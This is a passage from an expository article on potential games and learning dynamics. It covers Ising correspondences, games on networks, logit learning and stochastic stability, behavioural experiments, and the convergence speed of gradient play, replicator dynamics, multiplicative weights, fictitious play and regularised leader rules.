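| Prisoner's dilemma, 1996 payoffs | Defect | 1 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| Stag Hunt, stag worth 2 | Stag | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stag Hunt, stag worth 3 | Stag | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In the first game the coupling is zero, so each player's gain from defecting is the same whatever the other does. In the third game the field is zero, so the potential is equal at (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare). Both hunters prefer (Stag, Stag), but that preference appears only in k.

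With three or more players, fields and pairwise couplings cannot always express the potential. Suppose three people want the same lamp on, and each controls a switch that toggles it. The potential is s₁s₂s₃, which no sum of single and pair terms can reproduce. The review *Sociophysics models inspired by the Ising model* (2025) describes an extended Ising model for three-player games with such a three-way term. Counting the constant, a general potential for ten players with two strategies each has 1,024 coefficients, while an Ising potential has at most 56.

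### Games on networks

The pairwise form is more natural when people play the same two-player game with each of their neighbours. Each player chooses one strategy for all these games and receives the sum of the payoffs. Szabó and Borsos set the payoff for mutual cooperation to 1 and for mutual defection to 0. A lone defector receives T and a lone cooperator S. With + for defecting, each link in the network then has

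J = (1 − T − S)/4,

and each neighbour adds (T − 1 − S)/4 to a player's field. The couplings are symmetric because both players face the same payoff table, so the game has an exact potential on any network. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (2026) also shows this for a stag hunt on an arbitrary network, and uses the potential to find the pure equilibria.

On a square grid, three arrangements can maximise the potential:

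| Payoffs | Potential maximiser |
|---|---|
| T < 1 and S > T − 1 | Everyone cooperates |
| S < 0 and S < T − 1 | Everyone defects |
| T > 1 and S > 0 | Cooperators and defectors alternate, as on a chessboard |

Szabó and Borsos simulated a stag hunt on such a grid with T = 0.5 and S = −0.6, letting randomly chosen players switch whenever they gained. These payoffs give J = 0.275 and a field of 0.1 in favour of defecting. When half the players started as defectors, everyone ended up defecting, which maximises the potential. When only 2% did, most defectors were isolated and switched to cooperating. When they added two rectangular blocks of defectors to this second starting point, the blocks survived and could grow. The field is weaker relative to the coupling than in the grid example above, but a player still switches to defecting if at least two neighbours defect. A block can therefore grow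 when a cooperator sits between its edge and a stray defector, since that cooperator has two defecting neighbours.

If S = T − 1, the field is zero, and the grid can freeze into a patchwork of cooperating and defecting regions. Szabó and Borsos found that if indifferent players may also switch, these regions keep growing until one strategy takes over.

Players may also have different preferences. In *Asymmetric games on networks*, Zimmaro, Galam and Javarone (2024) give each player their own payoff table, which that player uses with every neighbour. They split each table into the same four parts as before and drop the part that depends only on the neighbour's choice. In a connected network, an exact potential exists if and only if all players have the same coupling, however much their fields differ.

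Their main example is a battle of the sexes, in which players want to agree but prefer different options. A player gets 1 from each neighbour who matches them on their preferred option, S from each who matches them on the other option, and 0 from the rest, where S is now a number between 0 and 1. Everyone's coupling is (1 + S)/4. The field is (1 − S)/4 per neighbour, positive for players who prefer + and negative for those who prefer −. If S varied from person to person, the couplings would differ and the game would no longer have an exact potential. It would still have a weighted potential, because dividing each player's payoff by their own coupling makes all the couplings equal to 1.

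Suppose that everyone in a large population is linked to everyone else, 40% prefer +, and S = 0.5. Everyone choosing +, everyone choosing −, and everyone choosing their own preference are all equilibria. The last is an equilibrium because even a member of the minority gets 0.4 from their preferred option, more than the 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 they would get from the other. The potential is highest when everyone chooses −, the majority's preference, and lowest of the three when the population is split.

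The split can also be fragile. Zimmaro and colleagues simulated 1,000 players who start at their preferred options and always choose best replies. The split lasted when each player had 300 neighbours but not when each had 30. With 30 neighbours, a minority player stays at + only if at least 10 of them choose +, and on average 12 do. By chance, some minority players have fewer than 10 and switch to −, which can push others below the threshold.

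### Markov random fields

A Markov random field is a set of random variables on a network in which, once we know the values of a variable's neighbours, learning any other values doesn't change that variable's probabilities. In *Graphical potential games*, Yakov Babichenko and Omer Tamuz show that these random fields correspond to potential games on the same network, if we treat games with the same unilateral incentives as one game.

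We turn a game into a random field by giving each profile s a probability proportional to e^P(s). With everyone else's strategies fixed, the odds of player i choosing one strategy rather than another are e raised to the difference in P, which equals the difference in player i's payoff. That difference depends only on the neighbours' strategies, so the probabilities form a Markov random field. We can also turn a random field into a game, provided every profile has a positive probability, by using the logarithm of that probability as the potential. So far the probabilities only describe the game. Whether people would play with these probabilities depends on how they revise their choices.

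For example, suppose three players stand in a line, with a coupling of 1 between neighbours and no fields, so P = s₁s₂ + s₂s₃. If player 2 is at +, the odds that player 1 is also at + are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, whatever player 3 does. Players 1 and 3 still tend to agree, but only because both tend to match player 2.

As we saw, the potential of a game on a network is a sum of terms for cliques. Luis Ortiz, in a separate paper also called *Graphical potential games*, points out that the largest cliques are pairs if no player's neighbours are neighbours of each other, as in trees and square grids. Any function of two spins is the sum of a constant, a multiple of each spin and a multiple of their product. So on a tree or a square grid, every two-strategy game with an exact potential is an Ising model, apart from payoff terms that players can't change by switching their own strategies.

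## Noisy choice: why play concentrates on the potential maximiser

So far, a probability proportional to e^P has only been a way to describe a game. In 1993, Lawrence Blume showed that players who sometimes make mistakes can end up dividing their time between profiles in just such proportions. The rule they follow is called log-linear learning, or the logit rule. Play starts at any profile and repeats three steps:

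1. Chance picks one player, each with the same probability. Everyone else keeps their current strategy.
2. This player works out what each of their strategies would pay against the others' current choices.
3. The player chooses strategy sᵢ with probability proportional to e^(βuᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)).

The number β is the player's precision. At β = 0 all strategies are equally likely, and as β grows the player almost always chooses a best reply. When β is positive, a mistake is less likely the more payoff it loses. Since β multiplies payoffs, its size depends on their units, so a precision of 1 with payoffs in dollars is equivalent to 0.01 with payoffs in cents.

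In the game where two players disagree but want to match, the potential is 4 at (+, +), 2 at (−, −), 0 at (+, −) and −6 at (−, +). At (+, +), player 2 gets 2 from keeping + and would get −2 from switching to −. If β = 1 and player 2 is picked at random to choose, the odds are e⁴ to 1 in favour of +, so player 2 switches about 1.8% of the time. Player 1 would lose 10 by switching, and switches about once in 22,000 opportunities.

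Physicists already had this rule. In 1963, Roy Glauber gave the Ising model a dynamics in which chance picks a spin and flips it with probability

1/(1 + e^(ΔH/K)),

where ΔH is the resulting change in energy and K is the temperature in suitable units. Under log-linear learning, a player with two strategies switches with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔuᵢ)). Since Δuᵢ = −ΔH, the two rules are the same, with β = 1/K. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, extend the equivalence to any game with an exact potential, using −P as the energy. For people, they suggest, the "temperature" could stand for mistakes, for small parts of the payoff that an observer can't see, or for the cost of finding out which option is best.

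### The long-run distribution

Let π(s) be the share of time that play spends at profile s in the long run. The result is

π(s) = e^(βP(s)) ÷ (the sum of e^(βP) over all profiles).

To prove it, take two profiles s and t that differ only in player i's strategy. Play moves from s to t if chance picks player i out of the n players and player i then chooses the strategy in t. The share of all steps that go from s to t is therefore

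π(s) × (1/n) × e^(βuᵢ(t)) ÷ Z,

where Z is the sum of e^(βuᵢ) over all of player i's strategies. The others make the same choices at s and t, so Z is also the same for moves from t to s. The two flows are equal if

π(t)/π(s) = e^(β(uᵢ(t) − uᵢ(s))) = e^(β(P(t) − P(s))).

Shares proportional to e^(βP) meet this condition for every pair of neighbouring profiles, a property called detailed balance. Each profile then gains as much time as it loses, so the shares stay the same. Play also approaches these shares from any starting profile, because every strategy always has some chance of being chosen.

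For the two-player game, the shares are:

| Profile | P | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+, +) | 4 | 25% | 66% | 87% | 98% |
| (−, −) | 2 | 25% | 24% | 12% | 1.8% |
| (+, −) | 0 | 25% | 9% | 2% | 0.03% |
| (−, +) | −6 | 25% | 0.4% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

At β = 1, for example, about 0.8% of all steps go from (+, +) to (+, −), and the same share go back. Play is at (+, +) far more often than at (+, −), but player 2 rarely switches away from it.

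Detailed balance requires an exact potential. The ratios π(t)/π(s) around a loop of four profiles multiply to 1, so under detailed balance the movers' payoff changes must add up to zero, which is the same test as before. In matching pennies, the changes add up to 8. Play still spends a quarter of the time at each profile, but at β = 1 the players complete the cycle in one direction e⁸, or about 3,000, times as often as in the other.

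### Vanishing noise

A profile is stochastically stable if its long-run share stays above zero as the noise vanishes, an idea that Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced in 1990. Under log-linear learning, the share of a profile s relative to that of a potential maximiser is e^(−β(P_max − P(s))). This ratio goes to zero as β grows unless s is a maximiser. In a game with an exact potential, the stochastically stable profiles are therefore the potential maximisers. Szabó and Borsos call Blume's discovery the most relevant application of potential games, because it gives a reason to single out the maximiser among the equilibria.

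If several profiles tie for the highest potential, the players spend equal time at each. In the Stag Hunt with a stag worth 2, for example, the hunters spend half their time at each equilibrium.

The order of the limits matters. Without noise, players stay at the first strict equilibrium they reach. With a little noise, they eventually leave every equilibrium, but they leave some much sooner than others.

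### Many players and moderate noise

The maximiser is always the most likely single profile, but with many players it can still be rare. Suppose that 100 players don't affect one another and that each picks their better strategy 95% of the time. All 100 do so at once only 0.6% of the time, though about 95 do at a typical moment. β has to rise with the number of players to keep everyone at the maximiser most of the time. Szabó and Fáth therefore distinguish stochastic stability from ensemble stability, which describes where play concentrates if the noise stays low but fixed while the population grows, and the two can give different answers.

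A group's behaviour can also change abruptly at moderate levels of noise. Zimmaro and colleagues apply the logit rule to their battle of the sexes in a large population where everyone plays everyone else. Suppose half the players prefer each option, and matching on the less preferred one gives a payoff of 0.6 instead of 1. The results depend on r, the precision multiplied by the number of neighbours. When r is close to zero, everyone chooses almost at random. Raising r at first drives the groups apart, and at r = 2 their equations imply that about 60% of each group choose their own favourite. Above about r = 2.7, this even split becomes unstable and one option takes over. By r = 4, most of both groups choose that option, including about 97% of the group that prefers it and 87% of the other group.

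### What the result depends on

If both players in the two-spin game always revise at once, each responds to the other's previous choice, and in the long run their current choices are independent of each other. At β = 1, each player still chooses + as often as when they revise one at a time (88% of the time for player 1 and 87% for player 2), but they fail to match about 22% of the time instead of less than 2%. *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates* studies revision by all players at once in games with local interaction.

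Lowering the noise doesn't always concentrate play on potential maximisers if players revise at the same time. Suppose the two friends trying to meet at a stadium can choose between two gates. If they go to different gates and both switch, they miss each other again. As the noise vanishes, friends who revise in turn almost always meet, but friends who always revise together meet only half the time. Jason Marden and Jeff Shamma showed in 2012 that play still concentrates on potential maximisers when simultaneous revisions are possible, provided they become rare quickly enough as the noise vanishes.

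**The potential must be exact.** Suppose we multiply player 1's payoffs in the two-spin game by 3. Neither player's best replies change, and P is still a weighted potential with its maximum at (+, +). But at β = 1, play is now at (−, −) about 86% of the time and at (+, +) only 13% of the time.

This happens because some mistakes lose a player more payoff than others. The smallest loss that would move play away from (−, −) used to be 2, from player 1 switching, but player 1 now loses 6 by switching. The smallest loss that would move play away from (+, +) is still 4, from player 2 switching. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, show more generally that the rule can fail to select potential maximisers in games without an exact potential. They also find that play still converges to the set of Nash equilibria in games with a best-response potential.

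In log-linear learning, a mistake is less likely the more payoff it loses. A common alternative is to assume that all mistakes are equally likely, so that what matters is how many it takes to leave an equilibrium. Szabó and Fáth give the example of N hunters who each play a stag hunt against all the others. A hunter who chooses Stag gets 5 against Stag and 0 against Hare, and one who chooses Hare gets 3 against Stag and 4 against Hare. Stag is the best reply only if more than two thirds of the others choose it. So it takes about 2N/3 mistakes to leave the equilibrium where everyone chooses Hare, but only about N/3 to leave the one where everyone chooses Stag. As mistakes become rare, the hunters spend almost all their time at the Hare equilibrium. Log-linear learning leads to the same equilibrium, since the two-player potential is 4 at (Hare, Hare) and 2 at (Stag, Stag).

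The two kinds of error can also lead to different equilibria. *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics* (Lim and Neary, 2016) uses a game in which 20 players choose between *a* and *b* and receive their average payoff against the other 19. In one version, 15 players get 0.58 for matching on *a* and 0.42 for matching on *b*, while the other 5 get 0.20 and 0.80. Equally likely mistakes select the equilibrium where everyone chooses *a*, while logit mistakes select the one where everyone chooses *b*.

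We can use the potential to see why logit mistakes favour b. The two matching payoffs add up to 1 for every player, so all the couplings are equal and the game has an exact potential. The difference in potential between the two equilibria depends on the players' total preference for each option. These totals are 15 × 0.16 = 2.4 in favour of a and 5 × 0.60 = 3.0 in favour of b.

Lim and Neary also recall a more general criticism by James Bergin and Barton Lipman, who proved that a suitable model of mistakes can select any equilibrium. A prediction that relies on noise therefore needs evidence about the mistakes people make.

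### How long the players must wait

Less noise makes play concentrate more on the maximiser, but it also makes players slower to leave other equilibria. In the original two-spin game, a player has to make a mistake before play can get from (−, −) to (+, +):

| β | Long-run share of time at (+, +) | Average number of revisions to reach (+, +) from (−, −) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 34 |
| 2 | 98% | 222 |
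| 5 | 99.995% | 88,000 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 1.9 billion |

For large β, the wait is close to 4e^(2β). The 2 in the exponent is how far the potential must fall along the easiest route out of (−, −).

In a large population, the potential may have to fall much further. If everyone in the stag hunt above chooses Stag, and each hunter receives their average payoff, the potential has to fall by about N/3 before Hare becomes the best reply. At high precision, the wait grows roughly like e^(βN/3), so adding three hunters multiplies it by about e^β. Szabó and Fáth point out that such waits make stochastic stability less relevant in practice.

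Local interaction can remove the dependence on population size. If everyone starts at − on the large square grid where every field and every coupling between neighbours is 1, the first player to switch to + lowers the potential by 6. Two neighbours who follow lower it by another 2 each, and a fourth player who completes a 2×2 block raises it by 2. Each later extension of the block first lowers the potential by 2, but once the block is large enough, the gains that follow exceed this loss. The potential therefore never has to fall more than 10 below its starting value, however many players there are. A larger grid also offers more places for a block to start.

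Lim and Neary cite work by Andrea Montanari and Amin Saberi, and by Gabriel Kreindler and Peyton Young, to support the view that convergence is typically much faster on networks than when players meet at random across a whole population. But convergence is not fast on every network. According to *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024), Montanari and Saberi's worst-case convergence time is exponential in the number of players.

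Maddux and colleagues, who use the two-spin game above as their example, prove a bound for all finite games with an exact potential. There are N players with A strategies each, where A is at least 4, and payoffs and potential lie between 0 and 1. Let Δ be the gap between the highest value of the potential and the next highest. If β is about

log(Aᴺ/ε) ÷ max(ε, Δ),

the expected potential comes within ε of its maximum after a number of revisions proportional to N²A⁵e^(4β), apart from logarithmic terms.

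For a fixed gap Δ, this time is polynomial in 1/ε, whereas earlier bounds for narrower classes of games were exponential in 1/ε. But it is still exponential in the number of players, N. Maddux and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable in general, because finding a profile close to the maximum can be NP-complete. If the players are interchangeable, only the number choosing each strategy matters, and the bound for a modified version of the rule becomes polynomial in N.

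The bound is a guarantee, so it can be much longer than players usually take. For two players with four strategies each, a single maximiser, Δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, β must be about 12.7 and the bound is roughly 10²⁶ revisions. In such a game the potential can fall by at most 1 along the way, so the actual wait should be closer to a modest multiple of e^12.7 (about 300,000) revisions.

Maddux and colleagues also say their bound may be loose. They consider a version of the rule in which a player compares their current strategy with only one randomly drawn alternative. The player then needs to know two payoffs instead of A, but the bound is only eight times as long. They also show that small errors in the payoffs players observe do not prevent convergence.

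### Do people make mistakes in this way?

Lim and Neary tested the logit rule with 240 students in Hong Kong. In each of 12 sessions, 20 students played one of three versions of the game with options a and b for 200 periods. Everyone chose at the same time, usually within 10 seconds, after seeing how many people had chosen each option in the previous period.

About 92% of choices were best replies to the previous period. The other 7.6% were enough to move play repeatedly from the neighbourhood of one equilibrium to that of another, between 5 and 27 times per session. But these deviations did not look like independent mistakes:

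- After deviating, participants deviated again in the next period about half the time. After a best reply, they deviated only 3–4% of the time.
- When a was the best reply, the group that preferred b deviated in 18–35% of choices, and the group that preferred a in 1–7%.
- Deviations became rarer over time.

In exit surveys, some participants explained that they had deviated to show others that they were unhappy with the current outcome.

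Lim and Neary also estimated how deviations depended on payoffs. Under the logit rule, people should deviate less when the best reply pays more and deviate more when the alternative pays more. No session showed both effects. In the pooled data, deviations fell with the payoff to the best reply but did not depend clearly on the payoff to the alternative. The two effects are hard to separate in this game because, for a given player and best reply, the number of others choosing a determines both payoffs, and when one rises the other falls.

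Other experiments give the logit rule more support. Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, found that 96% of choices in a network experiment were best replies and that people deviated less often when doing so would reduce their payoff more. Deviation rates differed between individuals, but there was little evidence that deviations came in clusters.

Mäs and Helbing (2020), in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, report two experiments with 260 participants in Zurich, and 96% of choices were again best replies. Groups of 20, connected in a computer network, chose red or blue in each of 150 rounds. Each participant received one unit for each of their four neighbours who chose the same colour, plus a bonus for choosing their preferred colour. Half the participants preferred red and half preferred blue.

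The logit rule fitted their choices well, with an estimated β of 1.5 per unit of payoff. At this β, people deviate about 18% of the time when doing so lowers their payoff by one unit, but only 1% of the time when it lowers their payoff by three.

In the first experiment, each participant had two neighbours who preferred the same colour and two who preferred the other. This game has an exact potential, which is the number of neighbouring pairs who match, plus the bonus times the number of players who choose their preferred colour. The bonus was 1 for three groups and 3 for another three.

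| Bonus | Potential if everyone chooses the same colour | Potential if everyone chooses their preferred colour | Result in all three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 + 10 = 50 | 20 + 20 = 40 | One colour took over |
| 3 | 40 + 30 = 70 | 20 + 60 = 80 | Colours stayed split |

Both of these profiles are equilibria in either version, and each time the groups settled near the one with the higher potential. The version with a bonus of 1 is the stronger test because most participants began with their preferred colour, so the groups had to leave one equilibrium to reach the other. With a bonus of 3, they only had to stay where they were. Leaving the split when the bonus was 1 lowered a participant's payoff by just one unit, which helps explain why 150 rounds were enough.

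Some people in Zurich also deviated on purpose. One participant kept choosing red, her preferred colour, when blue was the best reply. But the Zurich participants saw only their four neighbours' choices and didn't know the others' payoffs or the shape of the network. In Hong Kong, participants knew how both groups' payoffs worked and saw the whole population's choices, which gave them more reason to use a deviation as a signal. The logit rule may therefore describe people better when they know too little about one another to deviate strategically.

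## Learning without noise: where it ends and how long it takes

Players who never make mistakes stop as soon as none of them can gain by moving alone, even if the potential is higher elsewhere. A potential ensures that many simple rules lead to some equilibrium, but how long they take depends heavily on the rule. In one two-player game described below, players who take turns improving need 14 moves, while players who follow a classic learning rule need about 106 billion rounds.

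### One player at a time

Under better-reply dynamics, one player at a time switches to any strategy that raises their payoff, while best-reply dynamics require the switch that raises it most. In a finite game with a potential, both processes end at a pure equilibrium because of the finite improvement property. If there are several equilibria, which one the players reach can depend on the order in which they move.

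With this property alone, an improvement path could still be very long. A game with 100 players and two strategies each has about 10³⁰ profiles. If every gain is at least some amount δ, the number of moves is at most the range of the potential divided by δ. In the game with three drivers and two roads, all costs are whole numbers and Rosenthal's sum R lies between 10 and 15, so the drivers can make at most five moves.

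If players switch strategies only when they gain more than ε, each move raises an exact potential by more than ε, so they reach an ε-equilibrium after fewer than (P_max − P_min)/ε moves. This bound holds whatever order the players move in, even with infinite strategy sets, as long as the potential is bounded.

*Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) applies this result to publishers who edit their documents so that AI search systems will cite them. If the system gives all the credit to the document closest to its answer, the game may have no pure equilibrium. A softmax rule divides the credit more smoothly but still doesn't produce a potential game. Dekel and colleagues could guarantee convergence only for a narrow family of linear rules, although publishers in their simulations usually settled down under softmax too.

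### Everyone at once

A potential does not directly describe what happens when several players move together. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, give the example of two drivers and two identical roads. Each driver's cost is half the number of drivers on their road. If both start on road A, each has a cost of 1 and could reduce it to ½ by moving to B if the other stayed. They both move, so their costs remain 1, and they then both move back, repeating this forever.

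R would fall from 1.5 to 1 if only one driver moved, but it stays at 1.5 when both do. If we swap the names of the two roads for one driver, this becomes the coordination game of the two friends who keep missing each other at the stadium.

The same thing can happen even if the potential has a single peak. Suppose three firms compete as in the Cournot model, with price 1 − Q and unit cost c. A firm's best reply is to subtract the other firms' output from 1 − c and produce half of the remainder. If all three start at zero, each firm then chooses (1 − c)/2. Each firm's two rivals now produce 1 − c in total, so its best reply is to produce nothing. The firms alternate between these two outputs forever, although they would converge to the equilibrium of (1 − c)/4 each if they took turns.

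### Gradient steps

The firms can avoid this cycle by moving only part of the way. In gradient play, each player changes their number in proportion to how fast their payoff rises:

new xᵢ = xᵢ + η × ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ,

where η is the step size. With an exact potential, ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ = ∂P/∂xᵢ, so the players are together taking a gradient step on P. Each needs to know only the slope of their own payoff.

For the three firms, the slope is 1 − c − qᵢ − Q. Each step multiplies the gap between total output and its equilibrium value by 1 − 4η, and the differences between the firms by 1 − η. With η = 0.2, these factors are 0.2 and 0.8, so the firms converge. With η = 0.5, each firm moves exactly to its best reply. The first factor is then −1, which produces the endless cycle we just saw. With a larger η, the swings grow until some firm's output reaches zero.

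More generally, small enough steps always raise a smooth potential. Let L be a bound on how quickly the slope of P can change. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues show in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (2026) that, for a broad family of rules, a joint step of length d raises P by at least d²/(2η) if η is at most 1/L. Because P is bounded, the players can't keep taking long steps. In gradient play, short steps mean that no player can gain much by changing strategy alone, so the players come close to an equilibrium after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε².

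If P is strictly concave and smooth, its only peak is the only equilibrium. If P has kinks, there can be other equilibria. Suppose two people choose numbers x₁ and x₂, and each receives −3|x₁ − x₂| − (xᵢ − 1)². Both would like to be at 1, but above all they want to stay together. The potential −3|x₁ − x₂| − (x₁ − 1)² − (x₂ − 1)² is highest at (1, 1). But if both are at 0, someone who moves a short distance h towards 1 loses 3h by leaving the other behind and gains less than 2h, so neither moves.

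Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić (2026), in *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization*, propose a rule for games with such kinks. At each step, a coordinator replaces the potential with a simpler function that lies below it and touches it at the current profile, and the players move to the simpler function's peak. They prove that this converges exponentially fast to the potential maximiser. Gradient methods tend to be slower when payoffs have kinks, and best replies may stop at a profile that doesn't maximise the potential.

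### Replicator dynamics

In a finite game, players can adjust their probabilities gradually. Under the replicator dynamics, which come from biology, the probability pₖ of strategy k changes at the rate

dpₖ/dt = pₖ × (payoff to k − the player's average payoff).

The potential rises at a rate equal to the sum of the players' payoff variances, each taken across that player's own strategies. It therefore stops rising only when, for each player, all the strategies in use give the same payoff. This is true at every equilibrium, but also at any pure profile, because a strategy with zero probability stays at zero. Players who start with some probability on every strategy can't converge to a profile that isn't an equilibrium.

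Take the Stag Hunt with a stag worth 2, and let the hunters choose Stag with probabilities p and q. Then

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2q − 1) and dq/dt = q(1 − q)(2p − 1).

Both hunters end up choosing Stag if p + q starts above 1, and Hare if it starts below 1. For example, starting from p = 0.2 and q = 0.9, the second hunter at first becomes less willing to hunt stag because the first rarely does. Meanwhile, the first hunter becomes more willing, which eventually makes the second more willing too.

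Near (Stag, Stag), the probability of choosing Hare shrinks roughly like e⁻ᵗ. Hunters who start close to the dividing line take longer. If p and q both start at ½ + δ for a small δ, the hunters need a time of about 2 ln(1/δ) to move clearly away from the line.

In larger games, it is harder to tell where a given start leads. Hirota (2026), in *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics*, gives a test that can confirm that players will reach a particular strict equilibrium and, in some cases, put an upper limit on the time they take. The test doesn't require the game to have a potential. In coordination games with two strategies per player, it identifies every start that leads to the equilibrium, but in random games the share of starts it confirms shrinks rapidly as the number of strategies grows.

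### Multiplicative weights and the size of the step

Multiplicative weights is a version of this process that runs in separate rounds. After each round, a player multiplies the probability of each strategy by a factor that shrinks as the strategy's cost rises, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The factor is 1 − ε × cost in the linear version and (1 − ε)^cost in the exponential version, where ε is the learning rate. The two versions are almost the same when ε is small.

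Palaiopanos and colleagues tested both versions on the two drivers with identical roads, using a very large learning rate, ε = 1 − e⁻¹⁰. If the drivers start with the same probability of choosing road A, other than ½, the exponential version almost always leads to a cycle in which both choose A with probability about 14% in one round and 86% in the next. When both are at 14%, road A is likely to be empty, so each driver multiplies the odds of choosing it by about 35, and both overshoot.

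With the same ε, the linear version takes both drivers almost exactly to ½, the game's mixed equilibrium, in a single round. In the exponential version, drivers who start close to ½ converge to it only if ε is below 1 − e⁻⁸.

The exponential version can also be chaotic. In a second example, the cost of each road is again proportional to its traffic, but one road costs 40% more than the other for the same traffic, and ε = 1 − e⁻⁴⁰. Play then has a cycle of length three. By a theorem of Li and Yorke, it must also have cycles of every other length and uncountably many starting points from which it never settles into any cycle. Paths from any two of these points repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and move apart.

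Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that the linear version lowers the expected value of R in every round until the probabilities stop changing. This holds in every congestion game, even if the drivers have different learning rates, provided each factor 1 − ε × cost stays positive. Changing the formula for the factor is therefore enough to ensure the decrease, without making the steps small.

### Rules that add up the past

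Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1949, is one of the oldest learning rules. In each round of a two-player game, each player chooses a best reply to the frequencies of the other's past choices. Equivalently, this is the strategy that would have earned the most in total against those choices. The second description also applies to games with more than two players.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and Monderer and Shapley proved the same for potential games in 1996. But players whose frequencies converge may still do badly. Suppose the two friends who want to meet start at different gates. Each then goes to where the other was, so they miss each other again. After two rounds, each has seen the other once at each gate and is indifferent. If both return to their first gate whenever they are indifferent,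 the pattern repeats forever. They never meet, even though each spends half the time at each gate, and in the equilibrium with those frequencies they would meet half the time.

Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, show that fictitious play can also be extremely slow. In their game, both players always receive the same payoff. With four strategies each, the payoffs are:

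| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| **Row 4** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The positive payoffs form a spiral from 1 in the bottom left corner to 7, which is the only equilibrium. From each number, one player can reach the next by switching alone. Players who start at 1 and improve in turn therefore need six moves. Under fictitious play they follow the same route, but they stay longer and longer at each stop:

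| Payoff | Rounds | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2–3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4–10 | 7 |
| 4 | 11–37 | 27 |
| 5 | 38–173 | 136 |
| 6 | 174–989 | 816 |
| 7 | 990 onwards | permanent |

In round 38, the column player switches to column 2 and the payoff rises to 5. The row player could then get 6 by switching from row 3 to row 2. But the column player chose column 4 in 34 of the earlier rounds, and against those choices row 3 would have earned 34 × 4 = 136 in total, while row 2 would have earned nothing. Row 2 gains only 1 per round on row 3, so catching up takes 136 rounds.

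Each stay lasts about k − 1 times as long as the previous two stays combined, where k is the current payoff, so the lengths of the stays grow about as fast as k factorial. If we continue the spiral in larger tables, players with six strategies each need about 4.6 million rounds to reach the equilibrium, and players with eight need about 106 billion. If they took turns improving their payoffs, they would need 10 and 14 moves, respectively.

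For any even number n of strategies, Panageas and colleagues prove that the number of rounds is at least proportional to 4ⁿ × ((n/2 − 2)!)⁴, however the players break ties. The frequencies don't come close to an equilibrium any sooner, because every approximate equilibrium puts almost all the probability on the highest payoff. A random start doesn't help much on average either, because the players have a 1/n² chance of starting at the beginning of the spiral.

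### Longer paths with more players

With more players, the path can be much longer. Suppose each of three players chooses 0 or 1, and everyone receives the same payoff:

| Profile | 000 | 001 | 011 | 111 | 110 | Any other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

Each profile on this path differs from the next in one player's choice. Profiles further apart on the path differ in at least two players' choices, so no single player can skip a step. Mathematicians call such a path a snake in the box. For n players, the longest snake passes through at least a fixed fraction of all 2ⁿ profiles.

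Anagnostides and colleagues prove that fictitious play stays at the kth profile of a snake for at least (k − 1)! rounds. The total number of rounds is therefore doubly exponential in n. It is at least 2^Ω(2ⁿ), where Ω(2ⁿ) means at least some constant times 2ⁿ. If we scale the payoffs so that the highest is 1, the bound applies to ε-equilibria with ε around 1/2ⁿ.

### Regularised leader rules

Fictitious play always follows the strategy that is ahead in total, however small its lead. Follow the regularised leader is a family of rules that soften this choice. The player chooses probabilities that maximise

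total past payoff − (1/η) × penalty.

The penalty is smallest when all strategies are equally likely, so it spreads the player's probability across strategies. With a commonly used penalty based on entropy, the probability of a strategy is proportional to e^(η × total past payoff). This is the exponential version of multiplicative weights. The formula resembles the one for log-linear learning, but it uses the total payoff over all past rounds instead of the current payoff.

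These rules are popular because they are no-regret if the player lowers η at a suitable rate, meaning that the player's average regret per round goes to zero whatever the other players do. A player's regret is how much more they would have earned by using the best single strategy in every round. The two friends who always miss each other each have a regret of ½ per round, since either would have met the other half the time by staying at one gate.

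When every player has no regret, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a distribution over strategy profiles in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one strategy. The set includes all Nash equilibria but can be much larger, so having no regret doesn't guarantee that players reach a Nash equilibrium, even in a potential game.

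Like gradient steps, regularised leader rules never lower the potential if η is small enough. But with these rules, a short step doesn't mean that the players are near an equilibrium. Suppose one strategy has paid 1 and another 0 for 1,000 rounds, and then the payoffs are reversed. The player will barely change their probabilities at first, because the second strategy's total payoff will take another 1,000 rounds to catch up.

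Anagnostides and colleagues show that this can make regularised leader rules about as slow as fictitious play. In a two-player game with m strategies per player, they can need 2^Ω(m log m) rounds, which corresponds to factorial growth, to reach an ε-equilibrium, even if ε shrinks only polynomially with m. This holds for every penalty that treats all strategies alike, with learning rates that are constant or fall like 1/tᵅ with α below 1.

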